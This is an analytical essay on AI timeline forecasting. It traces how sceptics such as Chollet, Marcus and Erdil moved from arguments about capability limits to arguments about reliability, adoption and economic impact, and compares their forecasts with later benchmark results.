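# How arguments for long AI timelines moved from capability limits to reliability, adoption and economic impact

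## What long-timeline arguments claim, and the steps from a capability to an economic effect

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive, and the dates they expect are called their "timelines". People with long timelines think it is more likely decades than years away. They once argued mainly from tasks that AI models could not do. As models came to do many of those tasks, the argument shifted to how often models fail, what they cost to run, how slowly firms adopt them and how small their economic effects are. Critics call this moving the goalposts. Defenders reply that transformation always required more than those tasks.

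The meaning of a "long" timeline has shifted. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued at length for a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. Nine years later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave twenty years as his median for the automation of all remote work and described his views as relatively bearish. The comparison is loose because the two forecasts have different endpoints, but Steve Newman makes the same observation in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, writing that before ChatGPT launched, most people would have thought "decades" quite fast.

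### The endpoint and the date

Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" with two definitions. The rough one covers any AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It defines AI by its effects, whereas terms like "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* draws the same contrast. Because the rough definition left so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a detailed one, which AI can meet in any of several ways. AI qualifies if it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It also qualifies if it can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages. AI-centred surveillance or weapons would also count if they drove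 a transition of that size.

The clause about jobs concerns what AI could do at a given price, not whether any employer uses it. Karnofsky thought that AI which met the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one as well, and much of the later dispute is about how likely that is. Muehlhauser (2019) was already complaining, in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

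Other writers use different endpoints. Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher writing in 2023, judge by observed economic impact. They note that trend growth in income per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with electricity, computers and the internet, and they want strong evidence before expecting AI to push it higher. Erdil's endpoint is the full automation of remote work, meaning everything people can do from a computer. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and is cited in an overview of AGI definitions by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, the podcast host uses two tests. One is whether AI can do about 98% of jobs as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person, and the other is whether it can automate 95%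 of white-collar work. He finds the white-collar test more useful for near-term debates because robotics is advancing more slowly.

Forecast years depend on the milestone chosen. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel gave the years on which he would take an even bet: 2028 for AI that handles a small business's taxes from start to finish, and 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a wider gap. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median year for AGI was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute defined AGI as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

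A milestone defined by AI's effects does not have to come later than one defined by its abilities. The same panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that the impact would reach level 9 or above. Yet they gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Averages and medians are not directly comparable, but some of these experts seem to expect an effect as large as agriculture's from systems that fall short of the institute's definition of AGI.

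Part of the spread in forecasts comes from how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report asking AI researchers in 2023 when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. In the next round, with answers from December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

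Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the gap of half a century or more between their answers should not be read as the time adoption takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reads it that way, and describes the occupations question as one that requires economic deployment. Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap. They mention framing as a possibility, and also that respondents to the occupations question had first estimated dates for four particular jobs and picked one they thought would be among the last to become automatable. These surveys are therefore poor evidence for slow adoption, though they do show how much a forecast date depends on the exact question.

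### Benchmarks, agents and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another and with people. Testers need tasks that they can state completely and mark quickly, which excludes much professional work. Newman takes an example from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that a bar exam tests knowledge of the law far more than a lawyer's practical skills, so a high mark is weak evidence that a model could practise law. Erdil makes a related complaint about forecasts that extrapolate benchmark scores, arguing that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work.

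An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, such as opening files, running programs or sending messages, and adjusts as results come in. Some people reserve the word for more capable systems. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noticed that Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, used it for something like an employee or intern one might hire. Two people can therefore agree on what the software does and still disagree about whether agents exist yet.

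A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Testers record how long skilled people need for each task in a set, run the model on the same tasks, and find the length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. An eight-hour horizon at 80% means the model succeeds on about 80% of tasks of this kind that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The horizon applies only to the kind of task in the set, which for METR's well-known series is mostly software. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo proposed a similar but broader measure, in which a "one-minute AGI" would beat most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have one minute for each.

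### The chain from capability to effect

Between a model's success on a test and a change in the economy lie several steps:

1. A model can do the task some of the time, under test conditions. This is capability.
2. It does the task reliably.
3. It does so at an acceptable price.
4. A product fits it into real work.
5. Organisations adopt the product.
6. Output and employment change.

Patel's tax example shows what each step involves. Two Anthropic researchers told him that by the end of 2026 a user would be able to tell an AI to do their taxes. The agent would search e-mail, shopping orders and work chats, write to people for missing invoices, decide which receipts are business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and submit the form to the US tax authority.

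Doing this even once is hard, and Patel gave reasons to expect delay. An agent has to work for perhaps two hours before anyone can see whether it did the job correctly, so each practice attempt is slow. Training also needs examples, and no collection of recorded computer use is comparable to the text on the internet.

An agent that has produced a few correct tax returns may still get others wrong. A return may involve a hundred small decisions, and if the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a return with no mistakes is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Real errors are not independent, some do no harm, and a good agent will catch some of its own, so the figure only illustrates how small error rates add up. Silently leaving out a source of income, which may lead to a penalty, is also worse than flagging a puzzling payment, which takes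 the owner a minute to resolve. And if the owner's corrections this year do not carry over to next year, the agent will repeat its mistakes. Patel thinks this lack of continual learning is the main thing that separates current models from employees.

The full cost of using an agent depends on its reliability, because someone has to pay for checking its work and for its mistakes. In an invented example, a bookkeeper charges $1,000 for the return. The agent costs $100 to run, the owner's time to check its work is worth $300, and an undetected error costs $5,000 on average. If the chance of such an error is 5%, the agent's full cost is $650 and the owner saves money. If the chance is 20%, the full cost is $1,400 and the bookkeeper is cheaper, even though the agent costs only a tenth as much to run.

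Definitions of the endpoint differ in how they treat cost. Karnofsky's clause on jobs requires costs in the same range as human labour, while Grace and colleagues asked about machines that work more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows inference, or running the model, to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. An AI tax agent that costs $4,000 a return could meet that condition and still have very few customers.

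The product step is to make the agent work in a real business. In a test, the documents may all be in one folder. In a business they are spread across a bank's website, several suppliers' portals and someone's inbox, and the agent needs permission to access each of them. It also needs a way to ask the owner questions, a record that an inspector could check later, and an update whenever the tax rules change. A bank that blocks automated log-ins could stop the product from working even if the model has no faults.

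Even a good product may sell slowly. The owner is responsible for the return no matter who or what prepared it, and an accountancy firm has a reputation to protect. Tax returns are also annual, so a firm that wants three years without errors before it trusts the agent will wait three years, however fast the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose account of slow adoption Newman summarises, divide the process into similar stages of invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion.

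Once most small businesses use the agent, their owners gain some days a year, and the gain to output depends on what they do with them. Accountants may lose the work, or move to advice that clients could not previously afford. Either way, preparing tax returns is a small part of the economy. Ramani and Wang illustrate the general point with an imaginary economy that only writes essays and constructs buildings. A hundredfold increase in writing speed might only double the size of that economy, because people still want buildings.

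Forecasters also treat this last step as a separate question. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, published in 2026, that included a scenario in which AI completes years of research in days. In that scenario, the economists expected the share of working-age Americans in the labour force to fall from about 61.9% to 59.3% by 2030. That is a modest fall for such an extreme scenario, but 2030 is also the date by which AI reaches those abilities in the scenario, which would leave very little time for adoption.

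The steps do not always follow in order. Businesses adopt unreliable tools when their output is easy to check, and developers learn from that use how to make the next version more reliable. Karnofsky's route through scientific research might also need very few adopters, if a handful of laboratories could produce the decisive technology. But separating the steps helps show where people disagree. Patel thinks large companies are slow because the models lack certain abilities, not because managers are stodgy, while Narayanan and Kapoor put much more weight on adoption.

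In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US workers and staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Only 5% of the US workers thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of four-fifths or more of the work they do now, but over half of the Anthropic staff thought so. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to differ mostly about the early steps. Neither group is a sample of people with long timelines, who may well differ from everyone else about the late steps.

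### Three forms of the capability argument

Arguments from what AI cannot do come in three forms, which are easy to run together:

- "Models cannot do X" is a claim about existing systems.
- "This method can never do X" is a claim about everything that researchers could build in a certain way, for example by training larger language models on more text.
- "X is required for transformative AI" is a claim about the world, and it could be true whether or not any model does X.

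Ramani and Wang's essay contains an example of each. They observed that robots could not do "easy" things such as tying shoelaces. They warned that current methods might not be enough, and repeated the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon. They also thought economic growth was highly unlikely to accelerate greatly without progress in manipulating the physical world.

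Suppose a robot ties a pair of shoelaces. From that day, the claim that models cannot do this is false. The claim that a particular method can never do it is also false, provided that the builders used that method. If they added something new, the two sides can argue for a long time about whether it is still the same method. The robot is no evidence either way on the claim that economic growth needs robots. Refuting that claim would require growth of the predicted size without robots, or a convincing account of how it could happen. Whether physical skill is needed also depends on the endpoint. It may be essential to Ramani and Wang's test of economic growth, but it is irrelevant to Erdil's test, which covers only work at a computer.

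The word "do" is also ambiguous. Someone who said that a model could not write a working program may have meant that it never would, or that nobody could depend on it to. A single success disproves only the first claim. Even so, many early "cannot" claims have failed, and for those the remaining question is what their proponents expected to follow once a model succeeded.

That depends on whether X was one requirement among several or the last thing missing. Ramani and Wang listed many hurdles and expected them to work together, so removing one only partly weakens their case. Patel, by contrast, predicted that a solution to continual learning would bring a sudden jump in the value of the models. He later argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that no fixed set of trained skills can automate even a single job, because the work changes from day to day and requires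 judgement learned while doing it. If a model learned on the job as people do and its value did not jump, he would have to give up his prediction or name a further requirement that he had left out.

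## How the arguments changed between 2019 and 2026

Other writers have already faced the situation that may await Patel. AI models did something that these writers had presented as hard for AI, and they had to say what followed from it. At least four different things could produce the general drift from capability to reliability, adoption and economics:

- A writer gives up one claim and puts another in its place.
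- A writer keeps the old claim and adds a new one.
- A writer held the later claim from the start but now stresses it more.
- New people take over the debate and bring their own arguments.

A writer who replaces a claim has conceded something. In the other three cases there may be nothing to concede.

### From puzzles to jobs

François Chollet is the AI researcher behind ARC, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. He called skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". A system with unlimited prior knowledge or practice could therefore be very good at any number of tasks and still have little intelligence.

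A test of intelligence in this sense must use tasks that practice does little to prepare for. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. By Chollet's account, language models made little progress at first, scoring 0% with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for a solution. Patel interviewed them that day in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, whose full title includes the claim that language models won't lead to AGI. According to a forum post, *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet also attributed some of the models' apparent progress to human annotators who patch their weak areas.

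Six months after the interview, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC within a $10,000 computing limit. A configuration that used 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase", said that o3 adapted to novel tasks as no earlier GPT model had, and told readers to revise all their intuitions about AI capabilities (quoted in Willison, 2024).

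Chollet acknowledged this promptly and plainly, but he did not give up his argument about the method. In the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, "has plateaued on true generalization". OpenAI had trained o3 further in step-by-step reasoning, and the model did far more computation before each answer, so Chollet could accept its score and still hold that pretraining had stalled. This claim is narrower than the one in the title of the 2024 interview, and it is harder to test because almost every leading model now combines pretraining with other kinds of training.

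In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), Thompson quotes Chollet as saying that AI still cannot operate without supervision, so there is "zero job from 2022" that it can perform end to end, including translation and customer support.

This is an odd test by the standard of the 2019 paper. Doing a job is a skill, and a developer might produce that skill by training a system on enormous numbers of examples, without making it intelligent in Chollet's sense. The mention of supervision connects the two claims. People supervise an AI system largely because they do not know how it will handle a case nobody foresaw, and Chollet set out in 2019 to measure how well systems cope with such cases. On that reading, he has added a practical consequence to a claim he still holds.

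If a company automated a routine job by training an AI extensively on it, that would refute the remark about jobs but not the claim about generalisation. The remark also sets a very strict standard, since an AI could take over nine-tenths of a translator's work without performing the job end to end.

### Reliability in 2022 and in 2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, may not be as clear an example of a sceptic changing his argument as he first appears. His best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was published in the magazine Nautilus in 2022. Four years later, he complained that a popular measure of AI progress ignored reliable performance. But he had used the wall metaphor before the essay. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) said that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and that Marcus had expected this since 2012.

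In his 2022 essay, Marcus argued that deep learning suited work where rough results are enough, such as finding a picture of a rabbit on a phone, but was not reliable enough for work where one error can kill someone. He opened with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who in 2016 had told people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, no machine had replaced a single radiologist. He worried most about situations unlike the training data. For example, a Tesla in self-driving mode had failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of a road, and the human driver had to take over.

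Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found what Marcus called "hallmarks of unreliability" in GPT-3 as well. When they gave the model a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

The complaint of 2026 was therefore not new. But the essay also made claims about what the systems of the day could not do, and later systems do much of what GPT-3 could not. Marcus wrote that GPT-3 could neither integrate information from basic web searches nor reason about the most basic everyday phenomena. He also emphasized a contest at the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program, one that follows explicit rules, had beaten the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

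Researchers had found "scaling laws", which relate a language model's performance to its size and the amount of its training data. Marcus also argued that these laws were observations that might not hold forever, and that they measured word prediction rather than comprehension. He recommended hybrids of neural networks and symbolic software.

In March 2024 Marcus added seven predictions about the economics of generative AI. Later that year, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a reply to a technology journalist, he judged that all seven had held. His list also included technical predictions going back to 1998. The only mistake he admitted was about Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. AI had beaten them sooner than he had imagined. Marcus was grading his own predictions, and he had worded some of them loosely, so the list is better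 evidence of what he argued and when than of his accuracy.

The 2026 complaint followed METR's announcement that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that 50% success is a low bar, that all the tasks are software tasks, and that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI. He noted that METR's graph for 80% success has the same general shape but much lower values.

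The second graph partly addresses Marcus's complaint. If the length of task that models complete 80% of the time keeps growing, models are becoming more reliable at tasks of any given length. But the graph does not show what length of task they complete 95% or 99% of the time, and Marcus is right that those levels of reliability matter when nobody checks the work.

In the same piece, he conceded that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was "a real advance". He did not accept that such progress counted against his 2022 essay, which he said was about "the limits of pure scaling". He described the essay in much the same way in an interview with Communications of the ACM. That description is a fair account of the essay's main thesis but omits what he wrote about GPT-3.

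Marcus claimed that the recent progress vindicated him. He argued that much of it probably came from symbolic tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. He may be right, but he did not estimate how much of the gain came from the tools rather than the models. Nearly every useful agent runs ordinary software, so he could claim almost any future success in the same way.

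### Two forecasters who moved in opposite directions

Patel also revised his forecast, but he lengthened his timelines as the models improved. In 2024 he challenged Chollet throughout their interview, though he called Chollet's case interesting. A year later, he wrote in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that trying to make language models useful had extended his timelines. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. He accepted that the newest models were really reasoning, but he thought they lacked continual learning, so he still paid a person to rewrite transcripts that a model could technically rewrite.

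His essay did not give his earlier dates, so the size of the change is unknown. His new dates of 2028 and 2032 were also well short of "decades" away. He is therefore better described as a new participant in the debate about usefulness than as a long-timeline sceptic retreating from an earlier position.

Patel wrote part of the essay in reply to people more confident than he was. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him to expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear in that case. He has since defended changing the test.

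Erdil's forecasts became shorter. In a podcast for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Erdil and Barnett compared their dates as the colleagues with about the longest and the shortest timelines there. The episode came out on 28 March 2025, according to Grilo (2025), in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, and the essay in which Erdil defended multi-decade timelines followed on 26 April. These are the estimates he gave:

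| Date of estimate | Milestone | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI that could do any job that can be done remotely | about 40 |
| March 2025 | The same | "maybe 30" |
| March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years in a row | about 35 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 20 |

Speeding up growth across the whole economy probably takes more than automating computer work, so the different endpoints could explain the gap between 35 and 20 years, but not the gap between 30 and 20, where both figures concern remote work. An AI has to be able to do a job before anyone can automate it, so full automation should, if anything, come later.

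Erdil did not mention the 30-year figure in the April essay. He may have given a rough number in conversation and a more considered one in print, where he worked from trends in revenue and computing power. Whatever the reason, the two figures were given four weeks apart and differ by ten years, which is as much as he said his forecast had changed in the sixteen months before the podcast. Differences of that size between such forecasts should not carry much weight.

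In the podcast he volunteered that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics in 2023, when he expected models to take perhaps twice as long to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as now seemed likely. He also said he had thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years' time, but now expected them to do so by 2028 or 2029. The error about revenue influenced him more because he thought revenue was better evidence of economic impact.

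Barnett asked Erdil why he did not "update all the way" if every revision shortened his timelines. Erdil answered that he was not sure he had revised often enough to reveal a bias. He then recalled that, before he knew much about AI, he might have put 30% annual growth 200 years away, which would be another revision toward shorter timelines.

He kept long timelines because he saw much slower progress in agency, by which he meant adapting plans and carrying out simple tasks competently. In competitive programming, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world. Yet Claude took about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, even though its training data included many guides to the game.

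Erdil's explanation is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. Evolution has had a long time to improve the abilities that nearly everyone shares, so human performance in them is hard to match. But chess programs needed about a 100,000-fold increase in computing and software progress to go from club player to world champion level. Erdil thinks this wide range of human skill suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess.

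### Erdil's case against forecasting from present limits

Three weeks before the podcast, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, criticised forecasters who reason from what AI cannot yet do. He contrasts extrapolating from past and present capabilities with estimating a task's intrinsic difficulty from the resources the human brain uses, the training data available and the cost of telling a system whether it has succeeded. He thinks extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, but fails for tasks that AI cannot do at all. He expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from this second group.

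Erdil's evidence is a series of forecasts that failed in the same way. In an influential 2013 paper on jobs and computerisation, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could perform only tasks for which a programmer could write rules. Deep learning removed that restriction. Economists then began to describe AI as a "prediction machine", because most systems between 2012 and 2019 learned to make predictions from labelled examples. Generative AI soon made that description too narrow. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. It includes none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and image generation.

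He makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation like this:

1. Language models could automate about 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
2. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, a figure that comes from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
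3. Automation saves 30% of the labour cost of a task, and labour is about half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 15%.
4. A 15% fall in cost is a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or about 17.6%.
5. The overall gain is 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8%.

Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models, and a poor one for AI ten years on, which should be able to do many tasks that no current system can. But even if the first number were raised to cover every task, the other numbers would limit the gain to about 4%, so his objection also has to apply to the assumptions about cost. Better AI would presumably change those too, but how much it would change them is a separate question from which tasks it can do.

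For tasks that AI cannot do yet, Erdil starts from the fact that the brain does them. He lists four things that should be enough to build a system that matches it:

- about 10¹⁵ operations per second while it runs
- about 10²⁴ operations for training
- as much training data as a person receives in a lifetime
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

In Erdil's view, developers already had the first three for most tasks but lacked the algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit he takes from thermodynamics. By early 2025 people had probably used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in all, and he expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He assumes that the number needed to find a good enough algorithm is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between the early 2025 total and 10⁴⁵. The growth would cover three of those 15 to 19 orders of magnitude,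 which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by 2030. He uses 20%, halves it in case the model is wrong, and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate depends mostly on the even spread across orders of magnitude, which he offers only as a conservative guess.

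A forecaster whose median timeline is two decades or more rejects the most familiar reason for long timelines, that generative AI has built-in limits. He writes that many current arguments for such limits would have predicted poorly if applied to the systems of 2016.

The criticism partly applies to his own reasoning. He warned readers against relying even on the current rate of capability change, but in the podcast he explained his pessimism partly by the slow improvement of agency. He could reply that Moravec's paradox concerns how hard the tasks are in themselves. His April essay does extrapolate, but from revenue and computing power. The criticism applies most directly to people who infer long timelines from a list of current failures, and much less to those who think the main obstacles lie outside the models.

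### Economic arguments that came early

Several people had made that second kind of argument years before. Ramani and Wang argued in their 2023 essay that slow sectors hold back a whole economy. Early that same year, the economist Eli Dourado made a similar case in *Heretical Thoughts on AI*. He thought that regulation and other obstacles limited housing, energy, transport and health, which are large parts of the economy, more than any shortage of intelligence did. This could be true even if models never failed a test.

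Both pieces came out within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a critic could read them as early responses to it. Marcus's essay is better evidence of continuity because he published it eight months before ChatGPT. In 2026 Thompson also used Marcus's example of radiologists, noting that their employment and wages were still rising.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a leading optimist about AI, told Patel in a 2023 interview that if language models produced disappointing economic value, the reason would be reliability. He did not expect that outcome, but sceptics who raise reliability today are using an argument he had accepted before most of the recent gains in capability.

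Arvind Narayanan gave a talk on "AI snake oil" in 2019, and the phrase later became the title of a newsletter and a 2024 book that he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. Their main target was the claim that software can predict what people will do, such as which applicants will succeed in a job. They accepted that generative AI was a real advance. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and they later renamed the newsletter after it. The paper does not replace their earlier argument, because the two concern different kinds of AI. It addresses the pace of change, which had not been the main subject of their work on predictive software.

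Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has hardly changed his position. In 2026 he still argued that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, however widely people use them. Many specialists shared his doubts about the method, at least until recently. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on a survey of 475 AI experts, in which 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They answered around the time of o3 or not long before, so the capability argument had not disappeared by then.

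In May 2026, METR's result for Mythos prompted James Pethokoukis to write *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Pethokoukis, 2026). He writes for readers who favour faster growth and technological progress. In his title he accepts the capability that Marcus was disputing over the same result that week, and he argues that a new record will not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. The two writers held different views and were responding to the same graph, but a reader who followed only the headlines might think that sceptics had changed their argument.

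### The cases sorted

| Person | Earlier claim | Later claim | Acknowledged a change? | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | 2019: intelligence is efficient learning of new skills, and skill alone is not enough | By May 2026: AI performs no 2022 job end to end | Yes, for o3's score in 2024 | Claim added |
| Marcus | 2022: deep learning is unreliable, and scaling will not fix it | 2026: a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance | Partly: Winograd schemas and Claude Code | Held all along, now stressed |
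| Patel | 2024: presses Chollet with objections | 2025: models lack continual learning | Yes, longer timelines | New speaker |
| Erdil | 2023: slow progress in mathematics and revenue | 2025: faster progress in both, but slow progress in agency | Yes, both errors | Claim replaced |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2019–2024: much predictive software does not work | 2025: AI will spread like earlier technologies | Renamed their newsletter | Claim added |
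| Ramani and Wang; Dourado | 2023: slow sectors limit growth | No later text compared | Does not arise | Held from an early date |
| Sutskever | 2023: reliability is the main risk to economic value | No later text compared | Does not arise | Held early, by an optimist |
| LeCun | Language models are the wrong method | 2026: the same | No change to acknowledge | None of the four |
| Pethokoukis | None in this debate | 2026: companies do not yet trust AI with the work | Does not arise | New speaker |

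Some of these labels are debatable. Marcus could also count as someone who added a claim, because he made economic predictions in 2024. Erdil replaced two of his forecasts but kept his broader view that economic transformation is decades away. None of the nine rows shows a sceptic replacing a whole argument about capability with an economic one. The clearest concessions are smaller and concern a particular benchmark, product or forecast.

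The table cannot show how common each kind of change is. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how sceptics' arguments shifted over these years, although such a count may exist. The nearest substitutes are a taxonomy and a survey, and neither tracks change over time. The educator Benjamin Riley drew up the taxonomy of what AI sceptics believe, which Marcus quotes with approval. Riley was responding to the journalist Casey Newton, who had divided the debate into a camp that thinks AI is real and dangerous and one that thinks it is fake. The taxonomy describes opinions at the end of 2024, and the survey of 475 experts asked about one claim on one occasion. A proper count would need a list of authors drawn up before anyone looked at how their views developed, with all of their arguments sorted by year.

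The missing count matters because everyone in the table is still taking part in the debate. A sceptic who decided in 2023 that he had been wrong about the models may have stopped writing about the subject, or may now publish as an optimist. A selection of today's well-known voices is likely to miss such people, who conceded the most, so it may make outright concession look rarer than it was.

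## The view that the change is a retreat

Critics can accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts even if no sceptic replaced one whole argument with another. The more serious charge is that sceptics did not revise their timelines when progress surprised them. They named obstacles and expected them to last, but AI systems overcame many of them early. If those obstacles were the reason for long timelines, losing them should have made the timelines shorter or less certain. A sceptic who keeps the same conclusion with the same confidence, and changes only the reasons, was probably never relying on the old reasons. Readers may then doubt that the conclusion depends much on the new ones either.

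Calling the change a retreat raises doubts about how far to trust the people making the new argument, but it cannot show that the argument is wrong. Slow adoption could hold AI back for decades even if everyone who predicts this was badly wrong about what the models could do.

### How quickly the obstacles fell

On ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, the best score in May 2025 was about 3%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95% for its GPT-6 Astra model. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. The best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in the fourteen months to September 2026. Epoch corrected many of the problems during that period, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but faulty questions could hardly explain most of such a large rise.

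Forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he found that progress had been faster than even he expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. Dan Williams (2026), a philosopher who is sceptical about imminent superintelligence, accepts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the record on capabilities seems to favour the people he disagrees with.

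| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters, 2022) | July 2025 | Williams |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming tasks | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
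| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, awaiting full validation | Todd |

The programming result is weaker than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, according to a note below the institute's article. A score of 33% therefore means five correct answers. When the experts made their forecasts, the four leading models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. The new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, therefore added only two problems to those that AI models had already solved.

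Shorter forecasts also did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research engineering, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. The one large miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

Some of Todd's misses can be explained without assuming any attachment to long timelines. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that steady progress can take a model from 2% to 4% in about the time it later takes to go from 10% to 20%.

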